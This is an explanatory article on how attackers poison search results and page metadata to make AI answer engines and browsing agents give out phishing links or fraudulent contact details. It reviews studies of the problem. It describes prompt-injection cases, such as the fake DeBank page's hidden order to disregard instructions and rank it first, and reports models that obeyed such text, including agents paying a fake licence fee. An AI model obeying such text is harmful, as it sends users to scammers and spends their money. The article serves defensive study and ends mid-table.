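# Search-result and metadata poisoning of AI navigation assistants

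## How AI assistants choose web addresses

Search-result poisoning and metadata poisoning are two ways of making an AI assistant give out a wrong web address. An AI assistant here means any system built on a language model that answers questions about the web or acts on it. The attacker publishes a page designed to make a search engine or language model identify it as someone else's, then waits for people to ask for the real one. The attacker's page is often a phishing page, which imitates a trusted service to collect passwords or other private data. Spammers have manipulated search rankings for decades, but now an AI assistant often reads the results and chooses a link, which people used to do themselves.

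An answer engine, such as ChatGPT's search function or Google's AI Mode, searches the web and writes an answer with links. A browsing agent opens pages, clicks and types for the user. If an answer engine gives a bad link, the user still has a chance to notice, but a browsing agent may follow the link and fill in a form on the page before the user can intervene.

### From a question to a link

People can ask an answer engine questions such as "where do I log in to my bank?" Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ten of these engines, five commercial and five open-source, in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. They read the documentation of the commercial engines and used them by hand, and they installed the open-source ones and monitored them through the server logs. They describe a single three-stage pipeline of understanding, retrieval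 and summarising.

In the understanding stage, the system works out what the user wants and whether the question needs a search. If it does, most products rewrite the question before searching; eight of the ten clearly did so. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries for its search partners. The bank question does not name a bank, so the rewriting has to supply the missing details. ChatGPT may use a rough location taken from the user's internet connection and, with the memory feature on, details saved from earlier conversations. A user in Leeds who once mentioned their bank might therefore set off a search for that bank's name plus "online banking login UK". Google's guide for website owners uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related queries that Google's model generates at the same time. A question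 about a weedy lawn might produce separate searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Pages therefore compete to match the generated queries rather than the user's original question.

The system then fetches candidate pages from an outside search engine or its own index and re-ranks them, scoring each for relevance and dropping the weak ones. Some products search only a curated set of domains. ChatGPT can send narrower queries after it gets the first results. Google's AI features use the ordinary Search index and ranking systems, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and could show it in normal results with a snippet. Search poisoning, the manipulation of pages or links so that a malicious page appears in search results, can therefore carry over into AI answers if it gets past the spam filters. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the full pipeline blocked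 over 99% of conventional search spam, but pages tailored to AI search got through more often.

In the summarising stage, a language model receives text from the remaining pages and writes the answer, usually with links to its sources. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the cited source and check. This advice is sensible for a question about lawn weeds but awkward for a login page, because the attacker wants the user to open the link.

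### The browsing agent's loop

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, describe a browsing agent that repeats a loop of sensing, planning and acting until its task is done. The agent observes a page, the model reasons about the next step, and the software carries out that step in a browser. The agent then observes the new state of the page, and the loop starts again. The actions are few and simple: go to an address, extract content, type into a field, or submit a form.

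Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write one turn of the loop as a formula:

aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

Here aₜ is the next action and sₜ is the agent's observation of the current page. T is the user's task, B is background information about the user, which can include private details, and Hₜ is the record of earlier observations and actions. Π is the agent together with its model. An attacker who controls the page controls sₜ, which can change the agent's action even when the task, background and history stay the same. On the next turn, the attacker's text is also part of the history.

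The contents of sₜ vary. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists three main sources. An agent can take a screenshot and pass it to a vision model. It can read the page's HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. It can also read the accessibility tree, a condensed list of buttons, fields and other interactive elements that browsers already produce for screen readers. Modern agents combine these sources because each has gaps. A screenshot may show where a button is but not where it leads, and the HTML can contain text that the page's styling hides.

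Guo and colleagues define sₜ as the page code and the picture rendered from it, neither of which includes the address in the browser's bar. An agent that clicks a link can be sure which address it has reached only if its software also provides that address.

Mudryi and colleagues describe a technique from Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, in which the model receives only a placeholder for a password and the software substitutes the real value just before typing. This keeps the password from the company that runs the model, but it does not establish whether the form on the screen belongs to the intended site, such as the user's bank.

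### Page metadata

Page metadata is text in a page's code that describes the page to machines. A harmless example needs a harmless domain, and Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, set aside the ending .example for documentation, so no real bank can have an address there. The login page of an imaginary Example Bank at bank.example might contain the following, slightly shortened:

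```html
<title>Log in | Example Bank</title>
<meta name="description" content="Log in to your Example Bank account.">
<meta property="og:title" content="Example Bank online banking">
<script type="application/ld+json">
{"@type": "WebPage", "name": "Log in",
 "publisher": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Example Bank"}}
</script>
<button aria-label="Log in to Example Bank">→</button>
```

The title appears on the browser tab and often as the headline of a search result. The description is a summary that search engines may print below it. The third line is a link-preview tag from Open Graph, a set of tags that Facebook introduced in 2010. Specification.website's *Open Graph protocol* explains that these tags control how a link looks when someone pastes it into a chat or a social network. The block in curly brackets is structured data in the JSON-LD format. Its fixed fields state what the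 page is about and who publishes it. The last line contains an accessibility label. A sighted visitor sees only an arrow on the button, but a screen reader speaks the label aloud, and an agent using the accessibility tree receives it as the button's name.

Websites can also provide metadata in a separate file called llms.txt. Howard (2024) proposed it in *The /llms.txt file, v2* as a short plain-text guide for language models, containing the site's name, a summary, and lists of links to its most important pages. Thousands of sites now have one, mostly for software documentation, and the revised proposal dates from August 2026. The file is still a convention rather than a ratified standard, and specification.website's *llms.txt* contrasts it with robots.txt, the older file that sites use to allow or refuse crawlers. An llms.txt file does not control access. Howard notes that anyone who can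 publish at a given path can put one there, including the owner of a single project on a shared host.

All of this text comes from whoever runs the page, or from a developer or plug-in working for them. The bank controls it at bank.example, but a fraudster running an imitation can copy every line above exactly. Normally nobody checks the text, and no step in publishing a web page compares the name in the "publisher" field with the owner of the domain. An earlier version of Google's *AI features and your website* asked site owners to make sure that their structured data matched the visible text, but the two can also match on a fake page.

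It is less clear how much weight assistants give to metadata. Google tells site owners that its generative features require no special structured data and that Search does not use llms.txt. The security company Zscaler, which sells protection against such attacks, suggests in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that agents can treat structured fields as stronger evidence than ordinary page text, though it says this varies by agent. The two positions are compatible because Google is describing what its own search product needs, while Zscaler is describing agents that take in a page's whole code.

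### Reading a web address

A page's author can type anything into its metadata but cannot simply type in somebody else's domain. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, call the full domain name the only part of an address that gives users identity information nobody can falsify. However, the domain name can be difficult to read.

The host name is the part of a web address between "https://" and the next slash. Its most general part comes last, like the country in a postal address. In login.bank.example, "example" is the ending, "bank" is the name that somebody registered, and "login" is a subdivision that the owner of "bank" created. The *Guidelines for URL Display* from Chromium, the software behind Chrome, use the term "registrable domain" for the part that identifies the owner. It consists of a public suffix, which is an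 ending under which independent parties can register names, plus one more label to its left. A suffix can have more than one label. The suffix in bbc.co.uk is "co.uk", so a rule that keeps only the last two labels would wrongly give "co.uk" as the BBC's registrable domain.

Everything else in the address is the site's own choice, and a dishonest site can choose to mislead. Treating .example as an ordinary ending like .com:

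| Address | Domain whose owner controls the page |
|---|---|
| login.bank.example | bank.example |
| bank.example.account-help.example | account-help.example |
| account-help.example/bank.example/login | account-help.example |
| bank-login.example | bank-login.example |

Only the first belongs to the bank. The last is a look-alike domain, chosen to be mistaken for a known organisation's domain. Other look-alikes replace a letter with a character that looks like it, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, or an identical-looking letter from another alphabet.

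People are bad at reading web addresses. In *What is this URL's Destination?*, Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) showed 23 addresses to 1,929 people recruited online and asked which website each one would open. About a third (32.9%) always chose the organisation named in the address, wherever the name appeared. Only 8.3% could reliably tell a familiar name in the subdomain from the same name in the domain. Heavy users of technology did only slightly better. The participants had been told to read the addresses and had no other task, so I would not expect a hurried customer paying a bill to do better.

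After parsing an address correctly, an assistant must also check that the domain belongs to the right organisation. A secure connection confirms that a page came from bank-login.example, but not that bank-login.example has anything to do with the bank. According to Chromium, the web's security model expects users to recognise which domains belong to legitimate organisations. Someone who asks an assistant where to log in does not know the right domain, so the assistant has to recognise it for them. To do so, it needs a known-good reference, which is an address for the organisation from a source that the suspect page cannot alter.

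### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the pages returned by the search as one run of text, with labels marking the source of each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended scheme, in which the model uses text from a web page as information but never follows it as instructions.

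Their experiments suggest that the labels are unreliable. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was attributing a passage to. Passages written like a user's message registered as the user's even when labeled as outside content. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The main attack tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 model families, which date from 2025.

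Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this fault to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A person who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. The phone companies put a stop to this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

It is doubtful that language models can have that kind of repair. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model has no internal division between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can train a model to prefer some passages over others, or mark which passages are data, but these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks complete protection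 may never come. He is writing about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system places text in outside content and the AI assistant treats it as an instruction. His example is a CV with hidden text that directs a recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

A web page can mislead an assistant about a login address with false claims as well as instructions. It can tell the assistant to recommend it, or it can state that it is the official site of Example Bank. The bank's registration of bank.example is a fact that does not depend on what any other page states, but the assistant receives the instruction, the claim and the fact as text. A model that never obeyed a web page could still repeat a false claim as established fact and send the user to the wrong site. A rule that outside text may inform but not command does not prevent this.

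### Three routes to a wrong address

An assistant can end up with a bad address in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The first way an assistant can choose an address is to invent it. A model that answers without searching, or fills in a link from memory, generates the address one likely token at a time, as it does any other text. The resulting address looks plausible but may lead nowhere, belong to a stranger, or be available for an attacker to register. This can happen without any poisoned page or malicious text.

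The second way an assistant chooses an address is retrieval. In an attack, the search stage returns an existing malicious page, and the assistant passes on its link much as a careless person would click a bad search result. Attackers can get a page into the results with old spam techniques or with generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing pages so that answer engines cite them. Legitimate businesses use GEO too.

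The third route is persuasion, in which the assistant has already retrieved the page and text on it convinces the assistant that the page is official. That text may be visible, hidden by the page's styling or placed in metadata, and it may be an instruction or a bare claim. Zscaler found a look-alike site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, that combined most of these methods. Its title, description and link-preview tags presented it as DeBank, its JSON-LD named the genuine DeBank domain as publisher, and a hidden block of text addressed language models directly.

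The same site also stuffed its title and tags with search terms, so it targeted both retrieval and persuasion. Real attacks will often combine routes like this. Experiments often test persuasion alone by giving a malicious page directly to a model. Others ask a live product login questions and count every wrong address, whatever the cause. The success rates from these two methods can differ widely even when both are correct.

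## Poisoned pages found on the open web

Security companies, Google and academic researchers have searched the public web for pages that target AI assistants and found thousands. Most have nothing to do with login addresses. Many are pranks or attempts by site owners to keep AI crawlers away. A few pose as someone else's official site. The fake DeBank page is the most useful of these to study because Zscaler described its code in detail and tested 26 language models on it.

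### The fake DeBank site

The attacker registered DeBank's exact name under a different domain ending, so a reader who checks only the name sees nothing wrong.

The page's title and tags contained phrases that people type to find DeBank's login page or dashboard, and its link-preview tags made a shared link look official. Its JSON-LD listed DeBank's real domain as the publisher, which didn't match the domain hosting the page. Software could check for that mismatch, although many honest organisations also publish pages on a second domain.

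The hidden text near the bottom of the page began with an order to disregard earlier instructions, a common opening for an indirect prompt injection. The attacker then presented the site as DeBank's authoritative website, with invented signs of trustworthiness. The attacker told models to rank it first in searches for DeBank's login page, app and wallet download, and even in searches about whether DeBank was safe. Models were also told to leave out one word that appears in the fake address but not in the real one. Everything else on the page could be a perfect copy, so the attacker had good reason to draw attention away from the address.

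Zscaler does not report what happened to visitors who tried to log in, how many people or assistants reached the page, or whether any public assistant recommended it. The company, which sells protection against such pages, describes "measurable real-world impact", but bases this on a test with an agent it built.

### Twenty-six models and three conditions

In that test the agent received the text of one or more web pages and had to identify which addresses were trusted for DeBank. Zscaler varied what came with the fake page:

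| What the model received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake page and the official DeBank site | 0 of 26 |
| The fake page and other web sources, without the official address | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake page alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from early 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Both companies have since released newer models.

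Zscaler reports that 2 of 26 models (7.7%) failed. This figure counts every model that failed under at least one of the three conditions. The failure rate was 3.8% in two of the conditions and zero in the third. Testing more conditions can raise the combined figure but cannot lower it.

The conditions correspond roughly to different kinds of product. An answer engine that searches for DeBank will usually find the real site as well, as in the top row of the table. A browsing agent that has just followed a link may see only the linked page, as in the bottom row.

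Zscaler does not report repeating any of the runs, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If each of the 26 models accepted the fake page once in 26 attempts, a single round of testing would produce one failure on average. It would also produce one failure if one model always failed and the other 25 never did. One failure in a single round is therefore not enough to tell whether every model carries a small risk or users should avoid one particular model.

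The pattern of failures also looks like chance. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake page when it appeared among other sources but rejected it when it was the only source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. If the conditions mattered as much as the choice of model, one would expect both models to fail where they had the least information.

Zscaler concludes that a known-good reference helps. This is plausible, because a model that has the real address can compare the two sites instead of relying on the fake one's claims about itself. But the test adds little support, since the difference is between no failures and one.

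The rate for real users could be higher or lower than 3.8%. The prompt's instruction to pick out the trusted addresses probably made the models' task easier, because it implied that some might be bad. A customer asking where to log in gives no such hint. But the test also guaranteed that the model received the fake page, which in ordinary use would first have to get into the search results.

### A fee for a fake licence

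The other campaign Zscaler describes targeted agents that help programmers. The attacker built a page that looked like documentation for a Python library and used search poisoning to attract people and agents trying to install the library or fix an error. In the page's JSON-LD, the attacker claimed that a $3 developer licence would clear the error and linked to a checkout page. Text positioned off the screen repeated the demand. The page also offered payment in cryptocurrency and generated a fake licence key after such a payment. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the fraud could work on them too.

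For this test, Zscaler gave its agent browsing and payment tools in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B, both from late 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both from 2025. Zscaler suspects that the structured format made the demand more persuasive, but it did not test the page without the JSON-LD.

Four of 26 is 15%, twice the merged figure for the DeBank page. The agent's instructions were to work independently and choose its own tools, and Zscaler set no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. A product that asks before paying would give the user a chance to refuse. The DeBank test involved only a judgement about which site to trust, with no payment, so the two percentages measure different failures.

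None of the four models that paid the fee was among the two that had accepted the fake DeBank site. Because these were single runs, this may again be chance, but it is a reason not to rank models by their performance against one malicious page.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier frauds, so the payments are poor evidence that this page earned anything. The attacker also produced many other pages. An account on GitHub, where programmers share code, held ten repositories that linked to similar sites, with themes ranging from restaurant bookings to visa applications.

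### Planted phone numbers and links

Attackers can also mislead an assistant without fully imitating the real site. In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a large campaign they call Dark Sourcery, according to *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language NEWSru.co.il article based on a report by the magazine Israel Defense. The attackers publish many posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, all written to suit search engines and AI systems. ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in Google's search results) then sometimes present a fraudulent phone number or a phishing link as a company's own contact details.

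The researchers' detection system found attacks on 374 brands, including airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, and US banks such as Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. A passenger who wants to change a flight may get the number of a fake call centre. The operator offers to make the change, then asks for card details or charges far more than the real price.

A planted phone number is harder to check than a planted web address. A careful reader can check whether the registrable domain in an address belongs to the airline, but the digits of a phone number don't identify its owner. The researchers advise people to confirm phone numbers and payment pages on the company's official site, but this helps only people who already know how to find that site.

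The method is older than AI assistants. Gizmodo notes that con artists planted fake customer service numbers in ordinary Google results for years. It also covers an earlier report by Aurascape, an AI security vendor, on scam numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. An assistant often presents the planted number as the answer, whereas a search page would have listed it among several results.

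Attackers targeted 374 brands, but NEWSru.co.il does not report how often an assistant repeated the false details. It also does not name the researchers' employer, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the researchers sell protection against such attacks. The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that such misinformation falls outside its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed the report because the model's answers varied too much for anyone to reproduce the results reliably.

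OpenAI's reason works badly for answers that vary by chance, though it would make sense for an ordinary software bug, which an engineer must reproduce before fixing. If an assistant gives a false number in one answer out of a hundred, someone who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if ten thousand customers ask, about a hundred will get the scammer's number.

### Counting injected text

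Three research groups have searched for injected text in bulk, whereas case reports describe pages that somebody noticed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, and Google published *AI threats in the wild* in April. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The groups' commercial interests differ. Google runs assistants that injected text can target, Palo Alto Networks sells protection against it, and the third group has no security product to sell.

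| Survey | Where the researchers looked | Injections found | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | No total given | Malicious category up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry | No total given | None given |
| Khodayari and colleagues | About half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses | 12,075 on 9,676 pages | No growth rate given |

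Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about eight of every million pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, then reviewed the matches because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. More than half of the matches were false positives. Google had the same problem, and used its Gemini model to sort the matches and human reviewers to check the result.

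The 9,676 pages with confirmed injections belonged to just 285 hosts. The sites' own operators had supplied about four-fifths of the injections, which they addressed to the machines that visit their sites. Most of the rest were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%, and few outsiders had slipped anything into a trusted site.

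Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. About half were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before a page, which browsers do not display. Another 1,996 were in structured data, mostly JSON-LD, and 221 were in page titles and meta tags, many of them in link-preview tags. The attackers behind the DeBank and fake licence pages were therefore using places where many other people already put injections.

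### How much of it is malicious

The three groups sorted the text by apparent purpose, and they drew the boundaries differently.

In its survey of the open web, Google found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses, and attempts to deter AI agents. One prank changed the assistant's tone of voice, and one site owner tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious, and found only a small number of attempts to steal data. Many of the pages' authors seemed to be experimenting, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods from published research.

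The 32% rise applies to the malicious category. Without a total, it could mean an increase from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google puts attempts to promote a business through AI assistants in a separate category, search engine optimisation. A page like the fake DeBank site, which contains a demand to be ranked first in searches, might well belong in that category. The rise is therefore weak evidence about fake login pages, though Google expects injection attacks in general to grow in scale and sophistication.

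Khodayari and colleagues labelled 8,894 of the 15,387 injections they found as attempts at disruption, nearly all of them meant to make a model produce garbage. They class these as offensive, although a site owner who feeds nonsense to an unwelcome crawler might call it self-defence. They labelled 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 as attempts to expose automated visitors, and only 13 as attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Some injections had more than one label.

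Text that could affect where an assistant sends people was less common but not negligible. The researchers found 1,521 attempts to manipulate the reputation of a product, person or source, including 542 that pressed the model to cite a particular page. One template, an instruction to send the user to another domain, appeared 1,262 times on a single host. The destination may not have been harmful, and counting injections rather than sites makes a practice on one site look widespread.

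Unit 42 reported more serious findings. Its four largest serious categories were data destruction (14.2%), getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), search poisoning (8.1%) and unauthorised payments (6.2%), together making up 38% of the total. Roughly another quarter falls under "others". Unit 42 graded severity by the harm the text would cause if it worked, so a crude one-line request to delete a database counts as critical even if no assistant would obey it. The sample also came from a security company's telemetry, which may not represent the web as a whole.

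Unit 42's individual cases are more informative than its percentages. One page imitated a well-known betting site and was labelled in its footer as the official site for Indian users and the only source to trust. Another site's meta tags contained a donation request and a link to a payment page. The most elaborate case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 injection attempts. Its author wanted AI ad reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad reviewer in real use.

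*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security vendor Forcepoint, covers ten cases ranging from financial fraud to the theft of access keys. Vendors' totals cannot simply be added together because their cases can overlap. For example, a fake running-shoe blog that tried to make agents buy a pair of shoes appears both among Unit 42's cases and in the list of sites that Zscaler connects to the fake licence campaign.

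### What a search for instructions misses

The surveys also differ on how much injected text people can see. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of its cases used plain visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of 15,387 injections as visible. Part of the gap arises because their sample includes injections in HTTP headers, which visitors don't see. But even among injections in ordinary page elements, only about 5% were visible, and about a third had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026.

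The betting site also shows a weakness in the method. Both Google and Khodayari and colleagues began by searching for typical instructions to AI systems. A page falsely labelled as official might contain none of those phrases. Without its hidden block, the fake DeBank site could still have misled an assistant through its false title, preview tags and publisher field, but a search for instructions would have missed it. Such a search would also miss an ordinary phishing page that copies a bank's title and tags exactly.

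The academic count is therefore a minimum for explicit instructions, as its authors acknowledge. It cannot be used to estimate how many pages carry false metadata, and none of the three surveys gives such an estimate. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it would miss planted posts on those sites.

It is also unclear how quickly the problem is growing. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. About two-thirds of the pages with a copy from a year before already contained an injection then, so much of this text was not a response to the latest assistants. The comparison cannot give a growth rate, because it starts from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and leaves out those whose owners had removed one earlier.

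### Trying real injections on models

A poisoned page is evidence that somebody tried to influence an assistant, but measuring how often this works requires a known number of attempts. Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models included open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and closed ones such as GPT. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read all the answers.

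The models followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers stripped the page to plain text and 1.1% when they supplied its HTML. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. One likely reason for the difference between formats is that HTML shows the model where a passage sits, for instance inside a comment or a hidden element, while in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence.

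Some of the low rates make the models look more resistant to injection than they are. About a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error because the page was too long for some of the models, and a model that fails to answer cannot follow an injected instruction. In six runs, the model recognised the injected instruction as malicious but still followed it.

These injections came from real sites, so the test is more realistic than one that uses laboratory examples. But the models only had to write a summary. They did not have to choose among search results, fill in forms or find a login page. The sample also came from a search for instructions, so the test provides little evidence about pages that contain no instructions but give false information about who runs them.

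## How often deployed assistants give wrong or malicious login links

Several groups have asked AI assistants ordinary questions, without planting any pages, and counted the bad links in the answers. These tests include the product's own search and filters, unlike tests that give a malicious page directly to a model. The published rates range from 0.28% to nearly 50%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

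### Four answer engines in June 2026

Netcraft, which sells a service that detects phishing sites and has them removed, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot for *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). It asked them about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers, using words a customer might use, such as how to get into an account online. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the 2,905 responses and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links.

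Those percentages are equivalent to about 49 responses and 58 links. The two rates differ because responses contained seven links on average, and one malicious link was enough for a response to count. Since the 58 malicious links were spread over 49 responses, roughly 40 or more of those responses must have contained exactly one. In most of them, the malicious link probably appeared among several harmless ones.

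Of all the links collected, 0.28% were malicious, and 1.7% of responses contained at least one malicious link. Neither rate is the chance that a customer lands on a phishing page. Customers probably open the top link or the one the assistant calls official, so that chance depends heavily on the bad link's position. Netcraft gives no figures for position, but it shows one Copilot answer in which the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page, on a look-alike domain that misspelled the bank's name. In another case, a question about the official website of Kohl's, an American department store, brought up a fake shop.

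Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft does not publish separate rates for the four products or say which models they were running. If the 49 bad responses were split evenly, each product would have about 12, so a handful of different answers could change the ranking. If every response were independent, the margin of error from chance alone would put the overall rate between about 1.3% and 2.2%. The real range is probably wider, because the questions covered only "several" brands and one well-placed fake page could appear in many answers.

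### The 34% figure from 2025

A year earlier, Netcraft had published a far more alarming figure in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, from April 2025, where to log in to 50 brands. In one prompt the user had lost a bookmark, and in another the user wanted to be sure they found the official site. Netcraft later described these models as "non-browser" assistants, so they were presumably writing addresses from memory.

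Over several rounds the models produced 131 different host names on 97 domains:

| Who held the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

The 34% figure combines the last two rows, which account for 33 of the 97 domains. Netcraft did not report any phishing pages among them. Most were probably invented addresses that had no website at the time, although an attacker could have registered some of them later.

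The 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, because each domain counts once however often the models gave it. If a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the bank's real address 99 times and a made-up one once, it has produced two domains, one of them wrong, which makes 50% by this method. Further rounds of testing would tend to raise the share, since a brand has only a few real domains but a model can keep generating new wrong ones. Netcraft wrote that the model returned the correct address two-thirds of the time, but these counts do not establish that.

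The 2025 figure, 34%, is the share of distinct domains that did not belong to the brand. The 2026 figure, 1.7%, is the share of responses with at least one malicious link, so a harmless dead address does not count toward it. Because the two figures measure different things, the difference between them does not show that assistants have become twenty times safer.

Netcraft instead concludes from the comparison that the risk has moved from invented addresses to live pages that attackers control. That may be true, but the change of product could explain the difference by itself. A model without search cannot find a phishing page that went up last week, and an answer engine can take addresses from its search results rather than invent them.

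Live phishing pages had also reached AI answers by 2025. Netcraft told Perplexity that a bookmark had stopped working and asked for the Wells Fargo login address. The top link was a fake page, and the bank's real site appeared further down. The attacker had built the page on Google Sites, a free service for making web pages, so its registrable domain was google.com. A customer who knew how to read the address would have seen that it belonged to Google, a company they trusted, and not to their bank.

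Early coverage conflated the two problems. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, introduced the GPT-4.1 experiment with a warning about criminals who write content to get into AI answers, although the experiment involved no such content.

### Invented domains and the people who register them

In 2026, Unit 42 published a study of how many invented domains are available for attackers to register, a practice it calls phantom squatting. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells web filtering meant to block these domains.

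The researchers built a software agent that gathered information on 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about their portals, dashboards and developer services. Two small commercial models, released in April and June 2025, answered the prompts. Unit 42 does not name them. Each model ran at three temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses the next token. Together they produced about 2.1 million different web addresses.

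Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, including a model's tendency to accept a false premise. If asked for the address of a billing portal that doesn't exist, a compliant model will make one up. The study therefore measures how many made-up addresses a determined person can get from a model. That is relevant to an attacker looking for names to register, but it doesn't measure the risk to customers asking ordinary questions.

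| Outcome | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not resolve to a working host | 809,455 | 37.28% |
| High risk, such as parked domains | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Confirmed malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |

Two-thirds of the malicious addresses were connected with malware, and 16.2% were phishing. The models produced about 2,140 phishing addresses, or one in every thousand addresses overall.

Reducing the randomness of the models' output lowered the share of addresses that failed to resolve only from 43% at the most random setting to 35% at the most predictable. The malicious share stayed around 0.6% throughout. The choice of model made a bigger difference to how many addresses failed to resolve, with 44.6% failing for one model and 27.5% for the other.

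Unit 42 extracted about 250,000 unregistered domains from the dead addresses. That total is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only about 87,630 addresses had an unregistered domain, too few to contain 250,000 different ones. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains of existing domains. Unit 42 may have sorted the addresses by their form, in which case some of the supposedly existing domains were also unregistered, but the published description doesn't make this clear. Even the lower number would give attackers many domains to register.

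Unit 42 then monitored the invented domains to see whether anyone registered them. On 8 March 2026, its models invented addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a phishing kit. Another domain, resembling a postal service's app, offered a malicious Android download 51 days after it was predicted. For two fake betting sites and a domain resembling a European bank's, the gap was between 35 and 45 days.

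The attackers may not have gotten the names from a language model. The postal marketplace attacker used an AI coding assistant to build the kit, according to files left on the server, but Unit 42 reports no evidence that the assistant also chose the domain. Fraudsters have long made up names by joining a brand to a word like "login" or "business", and with a watch list this long, some of those names will match by coincidence. People and models can evidently arrive at the same plausible name independently. For example, an attacker registered a fake domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates in April 2025, 11 months before the models came up with the same name.

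A better test would check whether criminals registered more names from the watch list than from an equally long list of brand-like names that no model had produced. Unit 42 doesn't report such a comparison, or any case of an assistant sending a customer to one of these sites. I think the study gives good reason to watch these names, but weaker evidence that attackers are already getting them from models.

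### Searches made from malicious pages

The highest rates come from an academic study, *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (2025). Luo, Peng and colleagues tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok and two Chinese assistants, Doubao and Kimi. They collected phishing addresses until late December 2024 and ran the tests within days, when ChatGPT Search was using GPT-4o.

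The researchers started with 24,037 addresses from three databases of malicious sites. They removed those whose pages were dead, blocked crawlers or failed some other check, then drew a random 100 from the remaining 325. GPT-4o reduced each page's title, headings and meta tags to five keywords, which were used as the search query.

So every search began from the metadata of a page already known to be malicious, which makes a match much more likely than it would be for a random customer's question. The searches were still plausible. One combined "MetaMask", the name of a cryptocurrency wallet, with four related terms. This is close to what a real MetaMask user might type, because a competent fraudster copies the words that customers search for.

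Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn each set of keywords into an everyday question. Adding up the results for all seven engines gives:

| Most serious result in the response | Keyword searches | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
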